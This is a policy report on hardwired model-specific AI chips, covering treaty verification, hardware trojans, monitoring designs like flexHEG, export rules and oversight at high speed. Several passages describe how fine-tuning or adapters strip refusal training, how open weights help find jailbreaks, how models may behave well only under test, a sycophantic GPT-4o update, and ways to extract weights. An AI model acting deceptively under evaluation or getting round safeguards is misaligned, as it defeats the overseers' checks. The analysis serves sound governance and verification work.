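One commitment to the weights is enough for the life of the chip. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) similarly notes that, with software that proves how an AI system produced an answer, the operator can compute the commitment once and reuse it in every proof because the weights stay the same between requests.

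The file has to contain the rounded weights. The HC1 runs a 3-bit and 6-bit version of Llama, so the 16-bit file that Meta published would not match its masks. A developer who commits to the original file must also commit to the rounding program, so that the inspector can run it and get the same rounded weights.

The comparison with the mask data would be difficult for an ordinary chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, considers re-running the design software to see whether it produces the same layout. It warns that the software may produce a different layout each time, and that running it on a modern design uses 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

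The layers that contain the weights should be much easier to check. In a mask ROM, each weight has a known position on a grid, so converting weights into connections is close to looking them up in a table. In the HNLPU, routing software chooses the path of each wire, but the inspector only has to follow each wire from its input to the region where it ends, and doesn't need to reproduce the routing. When the weights change, an inspector who has already approved the HNLPU's 60 shared masks only has to examine ten more for each chip.

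Even if the files match perfectly, the foundry could print some wafers with different masks. At the HNLPU's prices, a second set of weight masks for one chip would cost about $2.3 million, which would not deter a government. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) lists the places where someone could interfere, including the layout files, the mask sets and the wafers in transit, and notes that a single employee with access to the files might be enough. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the known countermeasures from design to production and finds that none gives sufficient protection alone.

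The other gap is in the design, because a chip can match its plans exactly and still have a backdoor that was in them from the start. Most hardware security researchers trust the designer and worry about tampering at the factory. Baker and colleagues point out that under a treaty between rivals, the designer may be working for the other side, so the inspector has to check the plans as well.

### Opening finished chips

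A laboratory can take a finished chip apart to find out what the foundry actually printed. Technicians remove one layer at a time by polishing or etching and photograph each with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues note that the chip industry already does this to investigate faults and settle patent disputes. The process destroys the chip, so an inspector can only examine a sample of the chips.

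For the declared model, only the layers that contain the weights matter. On the HC1 these are two metal layers of 815 square millimetres each. Assume that the microscope needs one pixel for every 10 nanometres and records 20 million pixels a second:

815 mm² ÷ (10 nm × 10 nm) = 8.15 trillion pixels per layer

8.15 trillion ÷ 20 million per second = 4.7 days per layer

Li estimates that renting a suitable laboratory costs $5,000 to $10,000 a day, so reading every weight on one chip would cost roughly $47,000 to $94,000, not counting preparation. Baker and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could save time, at extra expense, by opening several copies of the chip and stopping at a different layer in each, or by using a microscope with many beams.

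The cost of inspecting the weights depends on where they are in the chip. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer, which joins the transistors to the wiring, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer. Weights in upper metal are therefore in the cheapest part of the chip to inspect. Showing that the chip can run nothing else is more expensive, because the inspector also has to examine the transistors and their contacts.

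### How many chips to open

Suppose that 1 per cent of the chips in a large fleet are false, meaning that they contain something other than the declared model. A randomly chosen chip is genuine with a probability of 0.99, so the chance that an inspector opens *n* chips and finds only genuine ones is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times:

298 chips: 0.99²⁹⁸ = 5.004 per cent

299 chips: 0.99²⁹⁹ = 4.95 per cent

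If 1 per cent of the chips in a fleet are false, an inspector who tests 299 chosen at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The sample size needed depends heavily on how small a share of false chips the inspector wants to catch, but hardly at all on the size of the fleet, as long as the fleet is much larger than the sample.

| Share of false chips | Samples for a 95% chance of finding one | Samples for a 99% chance |
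|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

In a fleet of 300,000 cards, 1 per cent is 3,000 cards. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI computing as thousands of chips running for months, so a treaty's inspectors might well want to detect a share smaller than 1 per cent. At an assumed $2,000 a card, destroying 299 cards would cost about $600,000, and destroying 2,995 would cost about $6 million. In a fleet of only 3,000 cards, however, opening 299 would destroy about a tenth of the fleet.

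The calculation also assumes that the laboratory always recognises a false chip. If it recognises only half of them, the inspector needs 598 samples instead of 299. And the inspector must choose the sample from a complete list of chips, because an owner who keeps false chips off the list, or who decides which chips to hand over, can hide the false ones from a sample of any size.

An inspector could do better by opening one chip from every wafer. A standard wafer has room for roughly 60 chips the size of the HC1, and a foundry would normally print all of them with one set of masks, so false chips would come in whole wafers. The inspector would have to open about 5,000 of the 300,000 cards, but would detect even a single false wafer.

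Sampling works better against a cheat who has to stay hidden. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, borrows the idea of a "covert adversary" from cryptography. A state that secretly breaks a treaty has to escape detection every time, because a single discovery exposes it. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of discovery multiplied by the resulting loss exceeds the gain. Cankaya warns that the deterrent weakens if a cheat can plausibly explain a mismatch as a malfunction, which applies to chips as well. For a hardwired chip, the size of the mismatch would help an inspector tell the two apart, since a factory defect spoils a few connections and a different model changes millions or billions.

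The same calculation works inside a chip. If a retrained version of a model differs from the declared one in 1 per cent of its rounded weights, a random sample of 299 weights has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that differs, and a sample of 1,000 will miss them all about once in 23,000 attempts. The laboratory could photograph 1,000 small patches in hours instead of scanning for days. Sampling would not catch a careful edit to a few thousand of the 8 billion weights. The inspector needs the full scan or the mask comparison, which covers every weight, to detect that.

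### Circuits that should not be there

The difficulty of showing that a chip can run only its built-in model depends on the size of the circuit that might be hidden in it. To run a different model, the chip would need memory for that model's weights. Storing a billion 4-bit weights in SRAM would take 24 billion transistors, nearly half of the HC1's total. The owner could hardly hide that much memory, but might declare it as KV cache. The inspector would then have to find out what can write to the memory and which arithmetic circuits can read from it.

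A second model in read-only memory would be much smaller. Taalas claims to use one transistor per weight. At that density, a hidden model with a billion weights would take about 2 per cent of the HC1's transistors, provided that it could share the declared model's other circuits. An inspector would find it by accounting for every block of the mask ROM, but not by checking only 1,000 of the declared weights.

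The smallest circuits are the hardest to find. A few altered gates cannot hold a model, but they could open a way to load adapters into memory that the manufacturer described as closed. Dorschel and colleagues studied how well electron microscopes reveal such changes, using an earlier team's published images of four chips made in 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre processes. Chip designers assemble logic from a library of standard cells, each with one small function. In the 28-nanometre library, five pairs of cells with different functions looked identical in the images. In most of the pairs that looked most alike, one cell gives the opposite output to the other. The team designed a processor in which swapping two such cells makes every program run with full privileges. They worked from layouts and the existing images, and did not manufacture the altered chip.

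The team attributes the problem mainly to the cell libraries and not to blurred images, so sharper images of the same kind might not solve it. Images that show the chemical treatment of the silicon might separate some of the pairs, but would be expensive to produce for a whole chip. The team's remedy is for the designer to leave out the lookalike cells, with little loss of space or speed. A treaty could require this of any chip declared to be model-specific.

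The HC1 is made on a 6-nanometre process, and the study has no data below 28. The 28-nanometre library was clearly the worst of the four, but the 40-nanometre library had the fewest close pairs, so extrapolating to 6 nanometres would be a guess. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest at 7 nanometres in which 23 designers in four teams tried to leave no room for hostile additions in their layouts, while three experts tried to add them. Even the best layouts still had some weaknesses. An MSIC with a shared base may be more exposed than most chips, because the base includes transistors or counters that a given model doesn't use.

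Ideally, inspectors could examine every chip without destroying it. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, and *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) shows that a slightly modified digital camera can photograph a chip's circuits through its back while the chip is still in its product. The method is meant to rule out extra circuitry that could falsify the results of a chip's self-test. It could probably reveal an undeclared block of memory, but not an individual weight.

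X-rays can show far more detail, though not yet over a whole chip. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes three-dimensional images of a microchip with a resolution of 4 nanometres, fine enough to read weights. The scientists used X-rays from the Swiss Light Source, a particle accelerator, and first had to cut a sample less than 5 micrometres across out of the chip. Covering an HC1 would take more than 30 million such samples. Ordinary laboratories can't match that resolution. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) images chip features of 160 nanometres with a laboratory X-ray source, and finds that the industry has no good option for quick, non-destructive images finer than 500 nanometres.

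### Sending test questions

The easiest check, which needs no microscope, is to send the chip a set of prompts and compare its outputs with those of a reference program running the committed weights. The scores that the chip gives to every possible token are a better test than the text, because two similar models often choose the same word but rarely give it exactly the same score. A GPU's scores can vary slightly from run to run, since it may add the same numbers in a different order. A digital MSIC's wiring largely fixes the order, so the inspector can reasonably demand an exact match. For the scores to match exactly, the reference program would have to copy all of the chip's rounding steps, so the manufacturer would have to disclose them.

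Even a short test of a dense model exercises the whole chip, but with a mixture of experts the inspector has to choose prompts that reach every expert.

Matching scores show that something is running the declared model, but it might not be the chip. A server could pass the prompts to a GPU elsewhere in the building. For now, an inspector could rule this out by checking that the machine returns correct scores at the HC1's speed for prompts its owner could not have predicted. Even Cerebras's processor reaches only about an eighth of that speed for one user. This evidence will weaken as programmable chips get faster.

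No number of test questions can show that the chip runs nothing else. A hidden model could stay inactive until someone entered a secret code. If the code had 128 bits, an inspector trying a billion codes a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. The owner could cheat more simply with an adapter, by clearing it from memory before the test and loading it again afterwards.

A manufacturer could also build in a circuit that reads out the weights and reports their hash. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans* argues that whoever alters a chip during manufacture can also alter any detection circuit on it. It also describes a more useful technique, based on a "golden chip" that the inspector knows to be correct. A laboratory could record a chip's power use and radio emissions during a test, then open that chip and confirm it is genuine. Other chips should give nearly the same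 signals in the same test.

### Secrecy and inspection

These methods are straightforward for Llama 3.1 8B or GPT-oss, whose weights anyone can download. If a company keeps its weights secret, the methods expose them to the inspector, who can read them from the masks. The foundry can read them too, because it needs the mask data to make the chip.

A better kind of commitment would reduce what the inspector learns. The developer can hash each weight separately, hash the results in pairs, and continue until a single hash remains. This structure, a Merkle tree, lets the developer reveal one weight and prove that it belongs to the committed file without revealing the rest. The developer has to mix a random number into each weight's hash, because otherwise the inspector could try all 16 possible values of a 4-bit weight.

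The inspector would choose 1,000 positions at random, photograph them on an opened chip, and ask the developer to reveal the weights at those positions. If the photographs matched the revealed weights, the inspector would have good evidence that the chip contained the declared model after seeing about one in 8 million of its weights. The rest of the opened chip could still be photographed, so both sides would need to watch the work, limit the images to the chosen patches, and destroy what was left of the chip.

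Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone of a fact without revealing the information behind it, could in principle let an inspector check the masks without seeing them. The developer would prove that applying the agreed conversion to the committed weights produces the mask data whose hash the foundry has confirmed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* deals with proofs about a model's outputs, which help less here because a GPU with the same weights could produce the same proof. Nobody seems to have tried a proof about masks.

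### What it costs to extract a model

Selling the chips also puts secrecy at risk, because each buyer receives a physical copy of the weights. Li regards this copy as well protected and estimates that extracting a model from the Immutable Tensor Architecture would cost over $50,000, compared with $2,000 for copying it from software. The claim that hardwiring makes theft 25 times more expensive comes from these figures.

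The figures behind the ratio do not agree with one another. Li's detailed breakdown puts the equipment for a software copy at $0 and the time at under an hour, while a chart in the same paper gives $1,000. For the physical route, Li lists equipment at $500,000 to $2 million, or a rented laboratory for three to six months:

Low: 90 days × $5,000 = $450,000

High: 180 days × $10,000 = $1.8 million

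This cost is 9 to 36 times the headline figure of $50,000 and 225 to 900 times the $2,000 figure. Elsewhere, Li gives the increase as 50-fold to 500-fold. The thief might not need the laboratory every day, which would lower the cost, but the claimed ratio of exactly 25 has no clear basis.

The comparison also assumes that the software thief already has access to the computer. Copying a file from an open machine is almost free, but copying it from a well-guarded data centre may cost far more than $2,000. Someone who buys a hardwired chip legally possesses the weights and can take as long as necessary to extract them. They also pay for extraction only once, since the resulting file can be copied for free. Li accepts that a model which cost more than $50 million to train would need additional protection.

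Measuring a chip's power use is cheaper than examining it under a microscope. Because the weights never change, power use follows the same pattern whenever the chip processes the same input, and an attacker who records enough of these patterns may be able to work out the weights. Nobody has yet extracted billions of weights this way. Li puts the price of the equipment at about $70,000 and says that countermeasures would add 10 to 20 per cent to the chip's area and power use.

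An attacker may be able to extract weights from Li's design by an even simpler method, which the paper does not discuss. The laptop supplies the list of 4,096 numbers that enters the first layer, and the chip returns this list multiplied by the layer's key and value tables. If every number but one is zero, the result is one row of each table, apart from some scaling that the attacker can calculate. Sending 4,096 such lists would reveal both tables and take about three and a half minutes at 20 tokens a second. Later layers would be harder, because other operations come in between. An inspector could use the same method to check the weights without opening the chip.

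### Programmable chips with a built-in monitor

The main alternative to fixing the model in the chip is to leave the chip programmable and supervise it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, which adds two components to an AI chip. A *guarantee processor* would check the chip's work against agreed rules, such as a limit on the number of operations in a training run. A *secure enclosure* would protect the chip and the guarantee processor from physical interference. The guarantee processor would be open to outside audit, and its rules could be changed only with the approval of parties named in advance.

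The enclosure can be tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it, which is enough to verify what a chip has done. Promises about what the chip will do require a tamper-responsive enclosure, which permanently disables the chip before an intruder can get around the rules. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that such claims about past and future behaviour are most useful in international agreements.

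FlexHEG and an MSIC require trust in different things. With flexHEG, both sides must trust the guarantee processor, its software, its secret keys, the enclosure and everyone who can approve an update for as long as the chip is in use. Once an MSIC has been inspected, trust in its main weights doesn't depend on secret keys or updates, but the inspector has to account for all 53 billion transistors on the chip. A guarantee processor can be small and simple. In the version that Petrie and Aarne favour, it sits on the path that data takes into and out of the chip, so nobody has to trust the much larger processor behind it.

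FlexHEG can also address how a chip is used, which an MSIC cannot. If the rules can describe a prohibited use, the guarantee processor can look for it. This is fairly practical for rules about training, since counting operations is a well-defined task. A rule against fraudulent emails would be much harder to write.

MSICs and hardware added to other chips would both take years to matter. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for leading models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They also discuss devices that owners could attach to existing chips, which would be quicker but easier to disconnect. Owners couldn't turn the GPUs they already use into MSICs.

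### Monitoring from outside

Cankaya doubts that rival states will ever trust each other's chips. His working paper classifies any processor that the relying side did not make itself as "always untrusted, even if inspected". One reason is that researchers have built hostile changes into a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its transistors, with no added gates and no change to the layout. Another is that nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades to build electronic devices that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple ones.

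He proposes monitoring the data centre from outside its chips. Devices on the network cables compute hashes of all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspecting side, while the owner keeps the data. The inspecting side later picks some hashes at random, and the owner must supply the matching data to a sealed computer room on site. Processors from both sides repeat the computation there and check whether the result agrees with the record, whether the model was approved and whether the use was permitted. Only an agreed verdict leaves the room. Guards and sensors must ensure that no data bypasses the monitored cables.

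If Cankaya is right about silicon, an inspector could never be certain that an MSIC runs only its model. But the small hidden changes that worry him could not turn the HC1 into a training chip, because that would take billions of additional transistors. They are a greater concern in a device that protects secrets, where one altered gate may be enough to defeat the protection.

Outside monitoring and hardwired chips could also support each other. The monitors would record an 84 MB adapter being loaded into an HC1, which neither mask comparison nor imaging can detect. The fixed model would make it easier to repeat a computation, because there is only one set of main weights and the circuits always work in the same way. Each side could check the record with MSICs from its own foundry, if the developer were willing to share the weights.

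| Claim | Inspected MSIC | FlexHEG | Outside monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The declared model | Mask comparison, imaging and test questions | The guarantee processor could check the weights as they load | Both sides repeat a random sample of the work |
| Nothing else | Large circuits can be ruled out; small ones probably cannot | The rules can block other models while the monitor is intact | Shows what ran, not what could run |
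| Number and place | Needs a separate count | Needs a separate count | Covers only monitored sites |
| Use | No evidence | As far as the rules can define it | Inspectors can screen the recorded text |

Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, network monitors, sensors for quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each might detect violations alone, though they caution that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested. An MSIC would fit into the first layer, and the other layers could cover some of its weaknesses. For example, foundry employees might report a second set of masks.

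Power sensors would work particularly well with hardwired chips. Taalas's ten-card server draws 2,500 watts, so a site with 1,000 of these servers should use about 2.5 megawatts, plus cooling. If the site regularly used 0.7 megawatts more, the extra power could run 1,000 H200s.

### Chips that nobody has declared

That measurement only helps at a site the inspectors know about. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from checking declared ones, and no property of an MSIC helps with that search. Mask comparisons, opened samples and test questions provide evidence only about the chips the owner has presented. A country could pass all these checks on 300,000 MSICs and still be training a new model on GPUs in an undeclared building.

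Neither FlexHEG nor a network monitor can observe chips that aren't fitted with it. To find undeclared GPUs, inspectors would have to trace the output of the factories that make them and rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, supplemented by satellite images. GPUs sold before an agreement came into force would be especially difficult to trace. Five thousand H200s draw 3.5 megawatts before cooling, so the building housing them would not have to be large.

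## What follows when a model cannot be changed

The wiring that lets an inspector check an MSIC years after its manufacture also prevents anyone from correcting the model in it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its chatbot model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). If GPT-4o had run on MSICs, OpenAI could not have sent out the harmful update, but it also could not have removed the flaw if the original version had contained it.

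### Testing the model that people will use

A company that hosts a model on GPUs can replace it without telling anyone, so a safety test shows only how the model behaved that day. With an MSIC, a regulator could buy one of the chips years later and repeat the test. Any difference in the results would have to come from an adapter or the software around the chip.

The evaluator has to test the rounded weights, though, since Casper and colleagues include quantisation among the changes known to make models less safe.

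A model with fixed weights can still behave differently in tests and in real use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, warns that leading models increasingly distinguish between the two. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would pass the test, and the foundry would then build its weights into every chip.

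### Why fine-tuning defeats open-weight safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can undo this with further training, called fine-tuning. The attacker trains the model on harmful questions with full answers until it stops refusing. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that this can be done in minutes with a few dozen examples. Tse and colleagues note that, with the right prompts, the attacker can get the model to produce the examples itself.

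Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that the best of these safeguards withstood only several hundred training steps when outside teams attacked them. Even thousands of steps may take just minutes and cost tens of dollars. Thousands of text models with deliberately disabled safeguards are already in circulation.

The owner of a model-specific integrated circuit (MSIC) cannot fine-tune its main weights. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists models that nobody can fine-tune, and models tied to particular hardware, among the tools governments might need to stop dangerous development. Clark, in *Import AI 421*, describes models that resist fine-tuning as a way to distribute AI more broadly. No software method reliably prevents fine-tuning, but a chip without adapter memory comes close to doing so.

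This protection is only useful if the weights are secret. Someone who wants an unrestricted Llama 3.1 8B can download it and retrain it on a GPU, without needing an HC1. Open weights also make the chip easier to attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that malicious actors may use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones. They could use the weights of a downloaded copy of Llama to search for prompts that get past its refusals, then try those prompts on the HC1. Any successful prompt would work on every HC1 for as long as the chips lasted, unless something outside the main weights blocked it.

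### What an adapter can undo

Hosted models are also vulnerable if the company lets customers fine-tune them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a successful attack of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adapter memory gives the owner of an MSIC a similar opportunity. Casper and colleagues list low-rank modifications among those that can make a model less safe, and a LoRA adapter is a low-rank modification. The adapter could cancel the effect of the model's refusal training, even though the main weights would stay the same.

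falkai expects this to be harder than fine-tuning an open-weight model, though possible for a well-resourced attacker, and expects any working method to spread. It would spread easily, because every chip of the same type contains the same weights. One adapter file of less than 100 MB would work on all of them.

The manufacturer could make the chip accept only signed adapters, but the chip's safety would then depend on the signing key, as with a locked GPU. Leaving out the adapter memory would be safer, but would also remove the best way to repair the model's own behaviour. Li suggests a hybrid chip with 30 to 40 per cent of the weights in SRAM. For a model with 7 billion weights, 2.1 to 2.8 billion would be rewritable. This would make the chip much easier to repair, but also much easier to tamper with, and it would no longer count as an MSIC.

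A developer could also keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering the training data. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences for open-weight models, but *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that it makes them much harder to retrain. The dispute matters less for an MSIC, whose owner cannot retrain the main weights. But the owner can still put the missing knowledge in the prompt. Casper and colleagues describe a model that knew little about biological threats but could answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or scientific paper.

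### What can still be changed

Even when the main weights are fixed, there are four ways to respond to a flaw. The operator can rewrite the system prompt, the instructions that its software places before the user's text. It can add filters, separate programs that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. If the chip has adapter memory, the developer can train an adapter on a GPU copy of the model to refuse new kinds of requests. The manufacturer can also recall the chips.

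| Remedy | Chip in a data centre | Chip in a customer's device |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator changes it for all users at once | The maker can update it online, but an owner who controls the software can delete it |
| Input and output filters | The operator updates them, and users cannot switch them off | An owner who controls the software can switch them off |
| Adapter | The operator loads a corrected one | The owner can remove or replace it, unless the chip requires a signed adapter |
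| Physical recall | The operator switches off or replaces the cards | The owner has to return the device |

The system prompt is the weakest of these, since users can often find wording that bypasses it. It also takes up some of the chip's small KV cache. A corrective adapter may have to compete for space with one the customer already uses, and keeping two adapters of equal size takes twice as much memory as one.

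Whether these remedies work outside a data centre depends mainly on who controls the computer around the chip. The maker of a sealed device, such as a hearing aid, could install its own software and reject any other. A plug-in cartridge like Li's gives the maker almost no control, because the owner's laptop computes attention and picks every token. Scher and Thiergart suggest running small classifiers alongside a model to check that its use follows the rules. They think this could be ready in one to two years, but that bringing all consumer hardware under a governance authority is probably infeasible.

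### A million chips with the same flaw

Suppose a model has been in use for six months when someone publishes prompts that reliably make it give dangerous answers.

A company that hosts the model can block the prompts with a filter the same day. It can also search its logs for people who have used them, suspend their accounts, and retrain the model over the following weeks. Every user then gets the corrected model, including those who would have preferred the old one.

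The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but as Tse and colleagues point out, this helps only where people choose to adopt it. Casper and colleagues counted over 3 million downloads a month of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop people from using those copies. Anyone who wants the dangerous answers can keep the old file and share it.

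Suppose the model is on a million HC1 cards in data centres. At ten cards per server, that is 100,000 servers, probably run by a few companies. These companies can install a filter as quickly as the host of an ordinary model can, and they can load a corrective adapter once the developer has trained one. They cannot return to an earlier model, and correcting the main weights requires a respin. At 60 chips per wafer, a million replacements would take nearly 17,000 wafers even if every chip worked, so most would arrive long after the first two months.

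If the million chips are in customers' devices, the maker can send a software update to those that are online. Otherwise, it has to rely on a recall. Li estimates that a device for a 7-billion-weight model would cost $167 to make at a volume of one million, so replacing them all would cost $167 million, excluding shipping. Using Li's more cautious estimate of the chip area, this would rise to about $350 million. Even that may be too low because the design probably needs more silicon than Li assumes.

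A large company could afford to recall a million chips, but it could not make the owners respond. If one in five ignored the recall, 200,000 flawed chips would stay in use. People who want the dangerous answers have a reason to keep the chip, unlike car owners with faulty brakes, who have a good reason to get them repaired. A recall is therefore more useful against accidental harm than against deliberate misuse.

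The chips still have one advantage over the downloaded model. As falkai notes, nobody can copy a chip the way they copy a file, so the million flawed chips cannot multiply, and their number falls as they wear out or owners return them. This helps only if the weights are not also available online.

### Speed and human oversight

falkai puts a fast human reader at about 5 tokens a second. The HC1 writes as much in one second as this person could read in 57 minutes. A B200 is already about 70 times too fast for the same reader, so people could not check everything a model wrote even before hardwired chips existed. The extra speed mainly reduces the time they have to stop it.

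Take an AI agent that writes 2,000 tokens before each action and then waits half a second for another program to carry it out. Its supervisor needs 10 seconds to notice a mistake and stop it:

B200: 5.7 + 0.5 = 6.2 seconds per action, or between one and two actions in 10 seconds

HC1: 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 seconds per action, or about 16 actions in 10 seconds

The supervisor could instead approve each action in advance. If approval also takes 10 seconds, an action takes 16.2 seconds with the B200 and 10.6 seconds with the HC1, so the faster chip loses most of its advantage. Dropping the approvals would make the B200 agent less than three times as fast, but the HC1 agent about 17 times as fast. A company that has paid for a fast chip therefore has a strong incentive to take people out of the process.

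Filters can work faster than people, but they need computing power. A filter with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion operations to check one token. An H200, at nearly 1,000 trillion operations a second, could check at most about 62,000 tokens a second, the output of fewer than four HC1 cards. A filter with half a billion weights could handle about 60 cards, but would probably miss more. The operator could hardwire the filter too, but could not then update it when someone found a way past it.

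Attackers benefit from speed too. With 200-token answers, an attacker could use one HC1 to try about 7 million variations of a forbidden request in a day, ignoring the time spent reading prompts. A hosting company could notice this and block the account, but nobody would notice if the attacker owned the card.

### How much more a fast model can do

A fixed model can become more capable if it has more time to think. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a rule of thumb for this. Each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training:

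10 times the inference: 10^0.7 = as good as 5 times the pre-training

48 times the inference, the HC1's lead over the B200: 48^0.7 = as good as 15 times the pre-training

Training Llama 3.1 8B took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations (six for each of 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens). Fifteen times this is about 10²⁵, the threshold that the EU AI Act uses to identify the models it regulates most strictly. This fifteenfold figure probably overstates the gain for this model. Forethought warns that many ways of using extra inference eventually stop helping, and that the benefits are greatest for tasks with checkable answers. The HC1 also has too little memory for a very long chain of reasoning, so it would have to use its speed mostly for many short attempts.

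Speed still matters for safety tests. An evaluator who asks each question once may conclude that a model cannot solve a dangerous problem that an owner who can afford a million attempts will solve. Developers also keep finding better ways to use extra inference, and some of these will work on chips already in use, so the owner may be able to do more with the same weights that passed the test.

### Would anyone hardwire a dangerous model?

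One reply to these concerns is that companies will hardwire only modest, already well-tested models. ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea*, a Finnish trade article, describes the technology as best suited to industrial systems and mass-market products with narrow, rarely changing tasks. falkai adds that the cheapest and most widespread chips will also be the least capable, and are unlikely to help anyone make a dangerous pathogen. The HC1 supports this view. Its model, Llama 3.1 8B, was small and had been public for 19 months when the chip appeared, so people had plenty of time to find its faults.

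Less capable models can still do harm. falkai suggests that someone could buy a few thousand cheap devices, remove their safeguards and use them to spread disinformation.

Bajic explains in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that Taalas chose Llama because it was small and openly available, but intends the HC2 for a leading model. SiliconANGLE reports that AMD wants Taalas's chips to work inside its Helios racks, which are built for large data centres. Customers there will pay most for speed on capable models.

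Commercial pressure also shortens the time for testing. A commentator quoted by Willison (2026) argues that developers recover much of a leading model's cost in the first few months after release, so every week of delay is expensive. If a model stays competitive for six months and the chips take two months to make, waiting for three months of public use before starting production would leave only one month to sell them. A developer would be tempted to send the weights to the foundry before release and finish testing while the chips were in production. If testers then found a serious flaw in an order of 300,000 cards at $2,000 each, the company would have to choose between scrapping $600 million of hardware and hoping that filters would be enough.

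A more cautious developer could release the model in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners first, then opened access more widely, and published the weights last. A company could similarly host a model on GPUs for several months before hardwiring it, though it would lose some of the chip's most profitable months.

The reply is probably right about cheap devices for now. It is weaker for data centres, where the incentive to hardwire strong models is greatest. Google, however, chose to keep Gemini's weights loadable, and data-centre operators can at least install filters. The most dangerous case would be a capable model in a device that its owner fully controls. falkai expects such devices to become more practical as developers train models whose weights are only +1, 0 or −1, because many more of these weights would fit on each chip.

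## How such chips could be licensed

US export law already requires licences for some AI chips, mainly according to how much arithmetic they can do per second. The formula suits GPUs, whose arithmetic can be used for any model. For the HC1, the result falls above or below the legal threshold depending on how the arithmetic is counted, and it does not depend on which model the chip contains.

### How US export rules measure a chip

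The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of goods that need an export licence. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips. The Federal Register (2025) printed the entry's definitions in January 2025. BIS has since changed where and when exporters need a licence, but its newer rules still refer to this entry.

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

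TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations. If the two numbers being multiplied differ in bit length, the longer length is used. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. An H200, with nearly 1,000 trillion at 16 bits, reaches almost 16,000.

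The second measure, performance density, is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could stay under the TPP limit by selling the same circuits as several smaller chips.

| Part of the entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
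| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The entry explicitly covers application-specific chips and in-memory processors, so an MSIC isn't exempt just because it does only one job. A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is exempt if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres. That would exempt a device like Li's cartridge, whose 20 tokens a second correspond to a TPP below 5.

### The HC1 by the same formula

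The HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens a second, and each token takes about 16 billion operations (two for each of the model's 8 billion weights):

17,000 × 16 billion = 272 trillion operations per second

The HC1's weights have 3 or 6 bits, but the inputs they multiply may well have more.

| Bit length | TPP | Performance density over 815 mm² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,632 | 2.0 | Below the limits |
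| 8 | 2,176 | 2.7 | Below the limits |
| 16 | 4,352 | 5.3 | 3A090.b |

On these figures, the HC1 falls under the entry if its inputs have 16 bits but not if they have 8. However, the rule uses the theoretical peak, and 272 trillion is the throughput for one user. The peak is higher if the chip can work on several users' tokens at once in different layers. Three tokens at once would give a TPP of 4,896 even at 6 bits, which is enough for 3A090.a. With all 32 layers busy, the TPP would be about 52,000, more than three times that of an H200. BIS assumes the highest rate that a manufacturer claims in its brochures, but Taalas advertises speed in tokens per second.

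It is also unclear what counts as a multiplication. If the outside readers of Taalas's patents are right, many weights share each multiplication, so a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights needs only 65,536 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. A manufacturer could argue that the TPP is therefore a small fraction of the figures above, while BIS could reply that the chip delivers the results of all 16.8 million. The definition gives the operation as D = A × B + C, without specifying how to count it on a chip where B never changes.

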